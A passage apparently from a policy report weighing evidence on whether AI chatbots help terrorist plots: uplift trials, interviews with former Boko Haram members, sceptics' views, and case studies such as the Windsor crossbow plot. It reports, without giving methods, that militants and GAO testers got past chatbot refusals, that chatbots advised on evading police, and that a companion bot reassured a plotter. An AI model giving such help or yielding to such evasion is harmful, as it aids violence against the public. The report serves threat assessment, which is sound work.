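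AI makes a bigger difference when the task is to produce an answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems solvable at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds.

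On one long virology task, however, the group with AI scored slightly lower than the group without it (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers had given participants the central scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read a source rather than find one. If they are right, chatbots help partly by finding the right source, and a plotter who already has a good manual would gain less from using a chatbot.

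The laboratory result may have been weak because the novices lacked practical skill, like many of the militants Kenney studied. AI seems to help trained scientists less with laboratory work too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

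The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, working with RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step that people could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

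This makes the manual work look easier, because 12 successes out of 56 is 21 per cent but 12 out of 29 is 41 per cent. Some failures that looked like clumsiness had started with a wrong choice on a screen. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, so the others might have succeeded less often even with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with those models could well show more uplift.

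Accuracy matters because a model that complies but gives wrong answers may hurt the plotter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found that leading models complied with most requests for help with realistic hacking tasks but were only moderately accurate. They argue that a risk assessment should also examine whether attackers adopt the tools and how much damage they could then do. Their accuracy results are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, as RAND's test of Claude Code shows, but their argument about adoption still holds.

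The same improvement can also look large or small depending on whether a test measures single steps or the whole task. Suppose a task has five steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one, so about 3 per cent of novices finish. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60 per cent, about 8 per cent finish. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement, although the number of finishers would more than double. In a trial with 77 people in each group, an average of about two would finish without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

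If AI made four of the steps certain to succeed but could not help with the fifth, which depends on finding a willing seller, half of the novices would still fail. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottlenecks, which are tasks where a little extra help could quickly produce more successful attacks. Evidence on how terrorist plots end suggests that, for most plots, many of the bottlenecks involve other people.

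### The failure points that tests leave out

The tests mainly concern technical failure, which ended a small minority of the plots in the datasets. They provide much less evidence about how outsiders discover plots.

| Failure point | What the tests measured |
|---|---|
| Disclosure to other people | Nothing |
| Informants | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Whether chatbots suggested precautions, but not whether the precautions would work |
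| Chance encounters with police | Nothing |
| Technical failure | The quality of answers, and people's performance in hacking and biology |
| Poor logistics or coordination | The quality of written plans, but not secret purchases, meetings or teamwork |
| Loss of will | Whether chatbots discouraged users, and indirectly whether volunteers kept going |

The biology trial shows why a good experiment on technical skill can reveal little about secrecy. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging during sessions so that nobody could get outside help, and they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. These were sensible ways to isolate the effect of AI, but they also removed the people who might expose a real plot, such as a friend who hears something, a supplier who becomes suspicious or an accomplice who works for the police.

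According to ABC News, both platforms that GAO assigned to the bombing scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention. Nobody tested that advice against real investigators, and some plotters, like Yousef in Manila, ignore precautions they already know about.

Refusals and suspended accounts only inconvenienced GAO's investigators, who had no reason to fear the safeguards they set off. They could frighten a real plotter into giving up, or lead the provider to look at his earlier conversations. A test that records only whether the user eventually got an answer counts refusals and suspensions only as delays, although they might end some real plots.

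On loss of will, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted how often chatbots discouraged violence, but its testers had no violent intentions to give up. The onboarding effect in RAND's trial is more relevant, since motivation may have been part of it. In the biology trial, 13 of the 77 people with AI dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 12 of the 76 without it, so access to AI did not noticeably keep people going. This is only a hint, because losing interest in laboratory work is very different from losing the nerve to kill someone.

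### How a harmless plot could test the rest

Researchers could ask volunteers to prepare something harmless in secret, since they cannot ask them to plan an attack and see who reports them. For example, volunteers at a university might have six weeks to build a large cardboard sculpture and put it up in an agreed courtyard at a fixed time. They would have to buy and store materials and avoid telling anyone who might give the plan away.

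Other volunteers living nearby would know that some of their neighbours were preparing surprises, and would get a small reward for an accurate report and a small penalty for a false one. A team of student detectives would receive the reports, and a few volunteers would act as informants by offering help to people who asked around for it. Sperisen and colleagues similarly think that tests of hacking now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Starting with a sealed computer network would be easier than starting with a campus, because researchers could record everything both sides did.

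The organisers would randomly decide whether each sculpture had one builder or four. They would also decide at random whether the builders had no AI, an AI whose conversations stayed private, or an AI whose conversations a reviewer could read and pass to the detectives. For each project, they would record:

- whether the sculpture went up on time
- whether anyone discovered the plan, when, and from whom
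- how many outsiders the builders told, and why
- how many purchases and meetings other people could have noticed
- how many false reports the detectives received.

These records would supply some of the numbers missing from the earlier comparison of five plotters with one. Researchers could use them to measure how often each participant exposed the plan, whether people without partners confided more in outsiders, and how much a reviewer raised the chance of discovery. They could also check whether AI reduced the number of people who had to know about the plot or only produced more ambitious plans, with more for others to notice.

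Loss of will is harder to imitate, but the organisers could create a weak version of it by offering the builders a payment each week to give up. Those who continued could earn more by succeeding but would lose the payment if the detectives caught them. If builders with AI turned down the money more often than those without it, that would suggest AI can keep a wavering person committed. The organisers could also test whether a chatbot that pointed out the risks made people more likely to stop.

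If 30 per cent of projects succeeded without AI, the study would need about 160 projects in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent with AI. Comparing all six combinations of builders and AI would take many more. A cheaper first study could give individuals a harmless secret to keep for a month, with or without a chatbot to talk to, and count how many people they told.

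Participants would have to agree beforehand that others in the study might deceive them, and be free to leave at any time. Campus security would need to know about the study, and the projects could not involve imitation weapons, threats or anything else that might alarm passers-by. The researchers should publish how often projects were discovered and why, but not a guide to the methods that fooled the detectives.

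The success rates would be weak evidence about terrorism. Nobody in the study would risk prison, and a student who would immediately report a bomb plot might keep quiet about a cardboard sculpture out of friendship. Differences between the randomly assigned groups would be more useful than the rates. If builders with AI told half as many outsiders as builders without it, that would be some reason to expect real plotters with AI to leak less too. That result would not show whether someone who had planned an attack with a chatbot and told nobody would be willing to carry it out.

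## Interviews with former Boko Haram members, and the sceptics' view

Experiments with volunteers can show what people manage to do with a chatbot, but not how an armed group uses one. Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who specialises in technology and terrorism, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. They told her that the movement had teams whose job was to question chatbots, and that commanders used the answers before, during and after attacks. Her study for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out in July 2026.

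Boko Haram began in the early 2000s as a non-violent religious movement, according to *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025). It became an armed insurgency after an uprising in July 2009 and the extrajudicial killing of its founder, Mohammed Yusuf. It later split into two rival factions: JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State's global network. Juelich interviewed people from both. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and driven some 3.1 million from their homes, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

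### Who the witnesses were

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

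Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, and Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) gives 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024. Those are probably the dates of the events, because the study covers AI use from 2023 to 2024, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Only one witness could speak about 2025.

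If the later dates are right, the interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier. They were also describing chatbots much weaker than those of late 2026. A group with the same teams might get considerably more help from today's models, unless better safeguards prevented it.

### Trainers, teams and restricted access

Former ISWAP members said that foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State, whom they called "the white guys", had taught selected commanders to use chatbots. One former commander told Juelich about a session in 2023 or 2024 where dozens of members sat around a big screen. Chow reports that the man had never seen OpenAI's logo before. Another session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. JAS also received training, through different jihadist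 contacts.

Both factions then set up AI teams, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. The teams questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and trained other commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a team member, who sent back an answer.

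So AI created new jobs in Boko Haram rather than replacing people, and even the smallest of these teams had more members than most of the plots in START's data. The restrictions on access fit Shapiro's account of leaders who want control over their members. They also mean more messages, since each question and answer passes through several people. That would be a serious risk for a hidden cell, but a faction that runs its own camps can accept it more easily.

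The former members described questions about planning, logistics, operational security and weapons, including captured equipment that nobody in the group knew how to operate or repair. Commanders also asked for advice during operations, and afterwards asked what had gone wrong and how to do better. Juelich told AFP, the news agency behind eNCA's report, that the internet and experienced commanders had long helped jihadists, but that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new.

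In this account, people asked AI questions and decided what to do with the answers. Small Wars Journal suggests that AI is automating operational planning and decision-making, but the witnesses described receiving advice. None of the accounts describes an AI agent carrying out a plan.

The chatbots sometimes refused, which the former members considered a nuisance. Some users had learned to get past the refusals or asked the foreign trainers for help. Juelich did not test whether the same people could get past current safeguards. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since 2024, though GAO's investigators still got past them in spring 2026.

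ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek all appear in the testimony. People normally use these chatbots as hosted services, so the companies could in principle have seen the conversations. A company's report can lead police to a plotter in a city, but where the state has little control, there may be nobody to send, and closing the account may be the most the company can do. The conversations could still help an army or intelligence agency learn what the group was planning.

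### How much the testimony can establish

The interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots for more than propaganda, because people from two rival factions, trained by different contacts, told similar stories. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. There is also some outside support for the accounts of training. In an assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and Subrahmanian mention reports that the Islamic State's Khorasan branch has held AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. But witnesses from the same faction may have attended the same session or talked to one another since, so the 27 people interviewed may not have given independent accounts.

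The interviews are weaker evidence of how common this was. Juelich needed people who knew something about AI, and the factions let few members use it. Commanders and technical specialists were the right people to ask, but their accounts can't show how often a typical unit depended on a chatbot for its attacks.

The interviews provide the least evidence on whether AI made attacks succeed. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much Boko Haram's abilities improved or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage, in which several improvements together enable complex operations that no single one could have. That may be true, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the same operations would have happened anyway.

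One former fighter said that the group had once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent into an attack, and that it had learned from AI to use smaller, better-coordinated units. But a commander who has just lost 60 men has every reason to change his methods, even without AI. Some of the help that fighters remember as coming from AI may in fact have come from the foreign trainers who brought the laptops, since contacts like these have long passed on weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics.

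Former members might exaggerate AI's importance because an interviewer is plainly interested in it. They might also play down what they did themselves. Even honest users can misjudge a tool. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, faith in AI grew among participants without access to it. Many Boko Haram fighters were in a similar position, because they heard about the chatbot's advice secondhand.

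Those who followed bad advice and died could not give interviews either, but Juelich did hear about some failures. In one effort based on AI advice, 18 fighters died in training and eight succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Another former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," though AI advice had not spared those 18 men the trial and error.

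Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, thinks such interviews are most useful when combined with other sources. "Sitting alone, it's not perfect," she told the Washington Examiner. AI companies may notice suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have secret reports, and Juelich has first-hand accounts from former members. Hersman proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could compare what they know.

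### An insurgency can survive its mistakes

The plotters in Dahl's and START's data mostly had to stay hidden until they attacked. Boko Haram's factions hide particular operations, but not their existence or intention to keep fighting, so the same failure points do them much less damage.

| Failure point | Hidden cell in a policed city | Boko Haram's factions |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to other people | One call to the police can end the plot | The army already expects attacks, so only the time and place are secret |
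| Informants | An informant often leads to arrests | An informant may spoil one attack, but the faction carries on |
| Chance encounters with police | A traffic stop can expose the whole plan | In areas the state does not control, there may be no police to meet |
| Technical failure | It may use up the only attempt | Fighters can repair the equipment and try again |
| Loss of will | One person's doubts can end the plot | Other fighters can take the place of one who leaves |

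The factions also watch communities themselves. According to ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, each faction has a police service whose agents live among civilians as farmers, traders and craftsmen. Field commanders, who each have around 400 fighters, send men into a community days before an assault to gather information. Neighbours, who are a danger to plotters in a Western city, may therefore be working for the attackers around Lake Chad.

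Boko Haram's setbacks have had other causes. BICC's *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025) attributes the group's decline to pressure from the army, a leadership struggle, the split and fighting between the factions. A chatbot is unlikely to reconcile commanders who want to kill each other, though better advice might help against the army.

An insurgency can also practise, which Kenney found risky for militants in Britain and Spain. A faction with its own camps can rehearse what a chatbot suggests and discard what does not work. It can survive training losses, such as the loss of 18 people, that would wipe out a cell of five in a rented flat. A cell whose members die or go to prison also gets little use from a review of what went wrong.

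A small improvement is worth more to a group that attacks often. Suppose a method works 20 per cent of the time and AI advice raises that to 25 per cent. For a cell that gets one attempt, the advice turns failure into success one time in 20. A faction that attacks 100 times a year would have about five more successful attacks, and could learn from the 75 or so that still failed.

ISWAP did become more dangerous during roughly this period. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* describes a resurgence in which the group overran military bases in 2025. AI may have contributed, but so may drones, foreign trainers, the factions' informants and a military response that the same study calls largely reactive.

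Juelich's findings therefore apply only partly to hidden cells. A cell could ask a chatbot the same technical questions, but it could not easily hold a workshop for 50 people, keep a separate team to run the accounts or rehearse until something worked. ASIS International quotes Juelich's inference that similar training has probably reached other branches of the Islamic State, because the organisation shares technical skills among them. That is plausible for branches with their own camps, but for a few people in a European city, meeting a foreign trainer would be one more precursor act that somebody could notice.

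### The case for scepticism

Many terrorism researchers think that AI makes terrorists more efficient at some tasks but not much more capable. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because they are short of money and time, and because a new weapon that fails can get people killed, reveal a network or make the group look foolish. A group also needs a good reason to try a new method when its current one works, and guns and a few kinds of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

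Earlier warnings about new technology give the sceptics some support. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to attack the United States through its computers. Investigators have not yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, many attackers have used knives and vehicles. If officials devote money and attention to an imagined catastrophe, they have less for the attacks people are planning.

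The argument that terrorists like cheap, dependable tools is a better reason to doubt that they will adopt exotic weapons than to doubt that they will use chatbots. A chatbot costs little or nothing, anyone can learn to use it, and millions of law-abiding people have already shown what it can do. Byman and Subrahmanian say that terrorist groups tend to adopt this kind of technology, so on their account it would not be surprising if a cautious group used a chatbot to get more out of its guns and vehicles. Chatbots fit the argument less well on dependability, since a chatbot can invent an answer and the user may not find out until he acts on it.

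Byman and Subrahmanian also argue that AI cannot remove stress or inexperience, or supply the trust, money and organisation that advanced operations need. They expect it to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but allow that small gains matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Boko Haram fits that description well. It already had an organisation with commanders, money and battle experience, which a chatbot could help improve. Byman and Subrahmanian's assessment, which uses figures from late May 2026, does not discuss Juelich's interviews.

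Broekaert and Clarke point out that small gains in efficiency can compound. This applies better to a faction that fights every month than to a cell that attacks once. Broekaert does not doubt that terrorists are adopting AI. Small Wars Journal describes an analysis by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant increase in known plots involving commercial AI tools in 2025.

In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore predicts that many more attacks will involve AI in some way, but he doesn't expect AI to cause many more attacks. He thinks getting information faster is unlikely to make an attack more successful, because success depends on many other things. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person can find most information elsewhere,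 but argues that AI now lets people who lacked time, resources or ability get much further, much faster.

Neither Hadley nor Dass has figures on completed attacks that would settle the matter. Hadley's argument is strongest for plotters whose main difficulty is technical, and Dass's is strongest for those whom an informant or a worried relative would have stopped anyway.

### What counts as a change in the threat

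Juelich replies to the sceptics that researchers have "significantly underestimated" the extent and character of terrorists' adoption of AI. The two sides disagree about the facts. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. Juelich's witnesses, describing much the same period, said ISWAP already had trained commanders and a team answering questions about operations.

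Juelich has the better evidence on whether these teams exist. Earlier researchers relied largely on what groups left in online forums and messaging channels. Propaganda is easy to find there because its makers want people to see it, but a team that answers commanders' questions in private leaves nothing there. The lack of public evidence was therefore a poor reason to think terrorists were not using AI this way.

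Neither side has measured whether AI has made attacks more successful. Former members say that it helped, while Dass thinks it is unlikely to make much difference. Nobody has shown whether the effect is large or small.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. When Byman and Subrahmanian say that AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, they mean they don't expect entirely new forms of terrorism or a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. When Juelich calls AI misuse a present and growing threat, she means that an armed group already uses AI routinely. Klein takes a position between these two in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), where he calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. All three descriptions would be correct if a group used chatbots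 every day and fought somewhat better as a result, but still carried out the same kinds of attack as before.

Juelich also shares one of the sceptics' complaints. She told the Washington Examiner that public discussion has focused on chemical and biological weapons and overlooked the ordinary problems that militants bring to chatbots. Neither faction has acquired chemical or biological weapons, according to ADF Magazine. Some of her witnesses said they were open to using them, which is a reason to keep watching the group but not evidence that AI has brought it closer to acquiring them.

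Researchers might be able to estimate the effect on ordinary attacks, because the training did not reach every commander at once. They could compare the results of trained and untrained commanders before and after the sessions. Suppose 30 per cent of attacks succeeded in both groups beforehand, and a year later the figure was 45 per cent for the trained commanders and 40 per cent for the others. The untrained commanders improved by ten percentage points without the training, perhaps because the army had withdrawn from some bases, so the training would account for only five points of the trained commanders' 15-point gain.

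Even those five points might not be due to AI. The trainers chose leading commanders, who may have been improving faster already, and the commanders got laptops and outside advice as well as chatbots. Researchers would also need to know who attended the training and when, and match those names to particular attacks. Former members could provide some of this information, and captured laptops or the companies' records might provide more.

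## Plots and attacks in which a chatbot was used

Boko Haram had foreign trainers and teams that questioned chatbots for its commanders, but the best-documented plots elsewhere mostly involve one person and an ordinary app. Three collections of cases clearly show that some plotters use chatbots, but they are much weaker evidence that chatbots change how plots end. In the case with the fullest court record, a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, the chatbot gave the plotter almost no practical help. It did affect his resolve, and seems to have both strengthened and weakened it.

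### What the three collections count

ICCT's October 2026 analysis examines twelve violent plots in which people used AI chatbots. It concentrates on Europe and North America and on operational use, which means help with preparing an attack, and it excludes supporters who only made propaganda with AI. New cases can be hard to assess. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager might have used AI to plan it, but the details were still secret two months later.

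Tech Against Terrorism uses a broader rule. Its tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, and lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the group's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025.

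The third collection is a database of 2025 plots and attacks in which people used AI for operational planning. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes three uses: learning about subjects such as explosives and operational security, making images of the planned attack, and refining tactics in conversation.

The figure of 70 deaths is the total for cases where AI was involved, not an estimate of how many victims would have lived if the attackers had never used it. One very deadly attack can account for much of such a total even if the chatbot's part in it was trivial.

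All three collections include only cases in which somebody used AI. They are useful for learning what plotters ask for, but like a list of only failed plots, they have no comparison group. If half the plots in a collection succeeded, readers would still need to know how often similar plots succeeded without AI to judge whether AI helped.

The rise in cases that Broekaert and Webber report for 2025 is also hard to interpret, because growth in chatbot use alone could produce it. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year and use chatbots at the same rate as everybody else. If that rate grows from 10 to 50 per cent, the number of plots involving a chatbot grows from 10 to 50, even if the chatbots never help anyone.

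In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) expected chatbots to turn up more often in investigations, partly because many people now use them instead of search engines. Wells also found that none of the public cases up to September 2025 appeared to show AI providing an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. That judgement predates the Delhi explosion and the events of 2026.

### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

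On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer saw 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. The judge, who heard six days of psychiatric evidence, gives the fullest account in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

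Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December 2021, when his plan was already well advanced. Hilliard found that he had conceived it earlier that year, before he became psychotic. Chail had applied for military and police jobs, at least some of them to get close to the royal family, and had looked for a gun on the dark web. He had bought the crossbow 23 days before joining the app.

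Chail's chatbot companion, which he named Sarai, contributed very little to the preparations. He did the buying, travelling and climbing himself. According to his journal, the chatbot told him his target would be at a castle. When he asked on 22 December whether he could act sooner than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right.

Fortune (2023) reports that Chail had shared his mission only with the chatbot, Sarai, and he wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone else. He told Sarai on 5 December that he was an assassin. A friend who heard that would have had 20 days to alert somebody. But Chail had already hidden the plan for months without a chatbot, so it is doubtful that he would otherwise have told a friend. He sent a video announcing the attack to his sister and about thirty other people four minutes before he surrendered.

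Chail told detectives that he was in what he thought was the perfect position when he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and that he then came out of hiding to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned his plan for this reason. In START's terms, this was a failed plot, ended by loss of will.

The judge's finding is stronger evidence than a newspaper report, but it is based partly on what Chail said two months after his arrest, when he had reason to stress a change of heart. His behaviour fits his account, since he apparently didn't try to hide the crossbow or his intentions. An armed officer might well have stopped him anyway. Chail received a prison sentence, which was to start with treatment in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital.

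### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, injuring six people. He was a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan. He shot himself just before the explosion, according to Fortune (2025), and left notes calling it a stunt meant as a "wake up call" for the country. Carrier Management (2025) reports that his writings also indicated he did not intend to kill anyone else.

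Police recovered his questions to ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. ASIS adds that he looked for guidance on evading the police. The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Scripps News that the answers contained only information already public online and included warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

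OpenAI has an obvious interest in that account, but the subjects Livelsberger asked about are consistent with it. Anybody can look up fireworks law, and he had years of military training. The chatbot probably saved him some searching, but no public evidence shows that he would have failed without it.

The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, summarises the 78-page review that the Las Vegas police published in November 2025. Livelsberger rented the truck four days before the attack, and federal agents found that he had bought firearms, fireworks and other materials in the days before it. That left outsiders little time to notice the preparations. His wife described marital trouble and erratic communication in the same period, which could have many explanations besides a plot. The police found his chat history on one of his phones after his death.

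The review assessed the police response, and its recommendations cover matters such as staff safety, communication and training, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). It therefore cannot show how much ChatGPT helped. The Department of Defense had by then classified Livelsberger's manifesto and ended the local investigation.

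The attack succeeded by START's narrow definition, because the planned violent act took place. The police judged that the vehicle bomb could have caused mass casualties, so the absence of other deaths could reflect Livelsberger's intentions, a weaker blast than he expected, or luck. Hours earlier, an attacker in New Orleans had killed 14 people. The technology Broekaert and Clarke mention in that case is a pair of smart glasses used for reconnaissance. The two men's intentions probably explain the difference in deaths better than the software they used does.

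### A school in Finland, and three thinner records

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT during six months of preparation. ASIS reports that he used a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan.

A knife attack on classmates takes little technical knowledge, so the chatbot is unlikely to have made this one possible. It might have done more to help him persist. Six months is a long time for a teenager to stick to a plan, and getting help with the next draft whenever he wanted it could have kept him working, though nobody knows whether he would have lost interest without the chatbot.

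The boy also wanted an audience, which a chatbot could not give him. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports allegations that he circulated his manifesto through WhatsApp groups, filmed the stabbing on Snapchat and asked online for someone to keep the video until his release. If he shared the manifesto, which he had polished with AI, before the attack, he gave other people a chance to stop him.

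Much less is public about the chatbot's part in three other cases:

- The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 had used an AI chatbot to research explosives, according to Varga.
- In New York in June 2025, police arrested a man for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks. Wells reports that he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it.
- In Tira, Israel, a 16-year-old consulted a chatbot about methods before attempting a knife attack on police, Varga writes.

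In the New York case, the evidence of AI use is the suspect's own account. Even if he told the truth, he may have misjudged how much the AI helped, as volunteers in the biology trial seem to have done.

Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026), a small firm's review of three American cases from 2025, notes that the public records include the plotters' questions but not the chatbot's answers. A wrong answer might have made a device less likely to work. Without the full conversations, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot helped the plotters, hindered them or made no difference.

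### How these plots ended

The table sorts the six cases by the failure point that ended each plot, if any.

| Failure point | Case | How it ended | Evidence of AI use | Did AI change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of will | Windsor, 2021 | The plotter gave himself up | Court findings | Possibly, in both directions |
| None before the attack | Las Vegas, January 2025 | The blast injured six people | Chat history recovered by police | Probably not |
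| None before the attack | Pirkkala, May 2025 | The attacker stabbed three girls | Accounts by researchers | Probably not the method; effect on resolve unknown |
| None before the attack | Palm Springs, 2025 | The attacker bombed a clinic | A researcher's account | Unknown |
| None before the attack | New York, June 2025 | Police arrested a man for throwing a device onto subway tracks | The suspect's claim | Unknown |
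| Unclear | Tira | The attacker attempted to stab police | A researcher's account | Unknown |

All six plots reached the stage START calls implementation. In START's data, which predate chatbots, only 42 of 114 plots got that far, and those 42 include stings. No informant, worried relative or surveillance team is known to have stopped any of the six before the final stage, whereas outsiders stopped 73 per cent of the unsuccessful plots in Dahl's collection.

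These six cases do not establish that chatbots helped people get past the failure points that stopped earlier plotters. They were chosen because they are among the better documented, which favours attacks. An attack makes news, and investigators then search the attacker's phone and find the chatbot conversations. A plot that police stop early, like the alleged one in Montreal, may leave few public details for a year or more. The record would also look different if it included plots that ended because an AI company reported a user.

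Attack methods have also changed. Two of the six attackers used knives, which rarely fail for technical reasons and need no supplier. A fairer comparison is with other recent plots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), so 53 per cent of the incidents were attacks. Cook reports that about half of the 45 terrorist attacks recorded in the EU for 2025 failed or were foiled.

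Three of the six plotters in the table clearly managed to use their weapons against people or a building, about the same share as in the wider figures for 2025. But with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 12 to 88 per cent, and even that assumes the six were a random sample. Six cases are too few to rule out that AI doubled plotters' chances of success, or halved them.

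The wider totals are also hard to use as evidence of AI's effect, because they moved in opposite directions in the United States and the EU, although chatbots were available in both. ISD found 27 per cent more incidents in the United States in 2025 than in 2024, and more than four times as many deaths. In the EU, the number of attacks fell from 58 to 45 over the same period, according to ASIS International.

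Definitions also make it hard to calculate what share of European terrorist attacks involved AI. The EU table for 2025 lists terrorist attacks in ten countries, but Finland is not one of them, so the table omits the Pirkkala stabbing. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026) relies on information from member states, and Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence, which has no clear political aim. Dividing the number of European AI cases by the number of EU terrorist attacks would therefore include Pirkkala in the first number but not the second.

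### Could better information make attacks deadlier?

Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst, argues that AI could make ordinary attacks much more effective, because technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI gave more attackers the knowledge that the Oklahoma City bombers had, deaths could rise steeply without any increase in the number of attacks.

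The datasets do not support the claim about failure, at least in Western countries, where technical problems alone stopped only a small minority of plots. The claim about severity is better supported, because most of the mass-casualty attacks that Jensen and colleagues recorded killed or injured fewer than four people.

However, Brobst's comparison does not show how much of that AI could supply. The Oklahoma City bombers had learned from military training as well as from manuals and a novel. Brobst also contrasts the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130, but the Paris attackers had a team and an organisation behind them. Livelsberger had military training and used a chatbot, and he killed only himself. Since he seems not to have wanted other deaths, his case is weak evidence against Brobst's view, but it doesn't support that view either.

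None of the six cases clearly shows a person who lacked the skill for an attack, got it from a chatbot and then succeeded. The Palm Springs and New York cases might show this if the full conversations became public. The Delhi explosion might too, although a cell linked to a wider movement could have learned the skill from other people.

### When a confidant agrees

Dahl found nine plots that the plotters called off, and there were probably many more that nobody discovered. If chatbots affect how often plotters give up, the effect could be large but very hard to detect.

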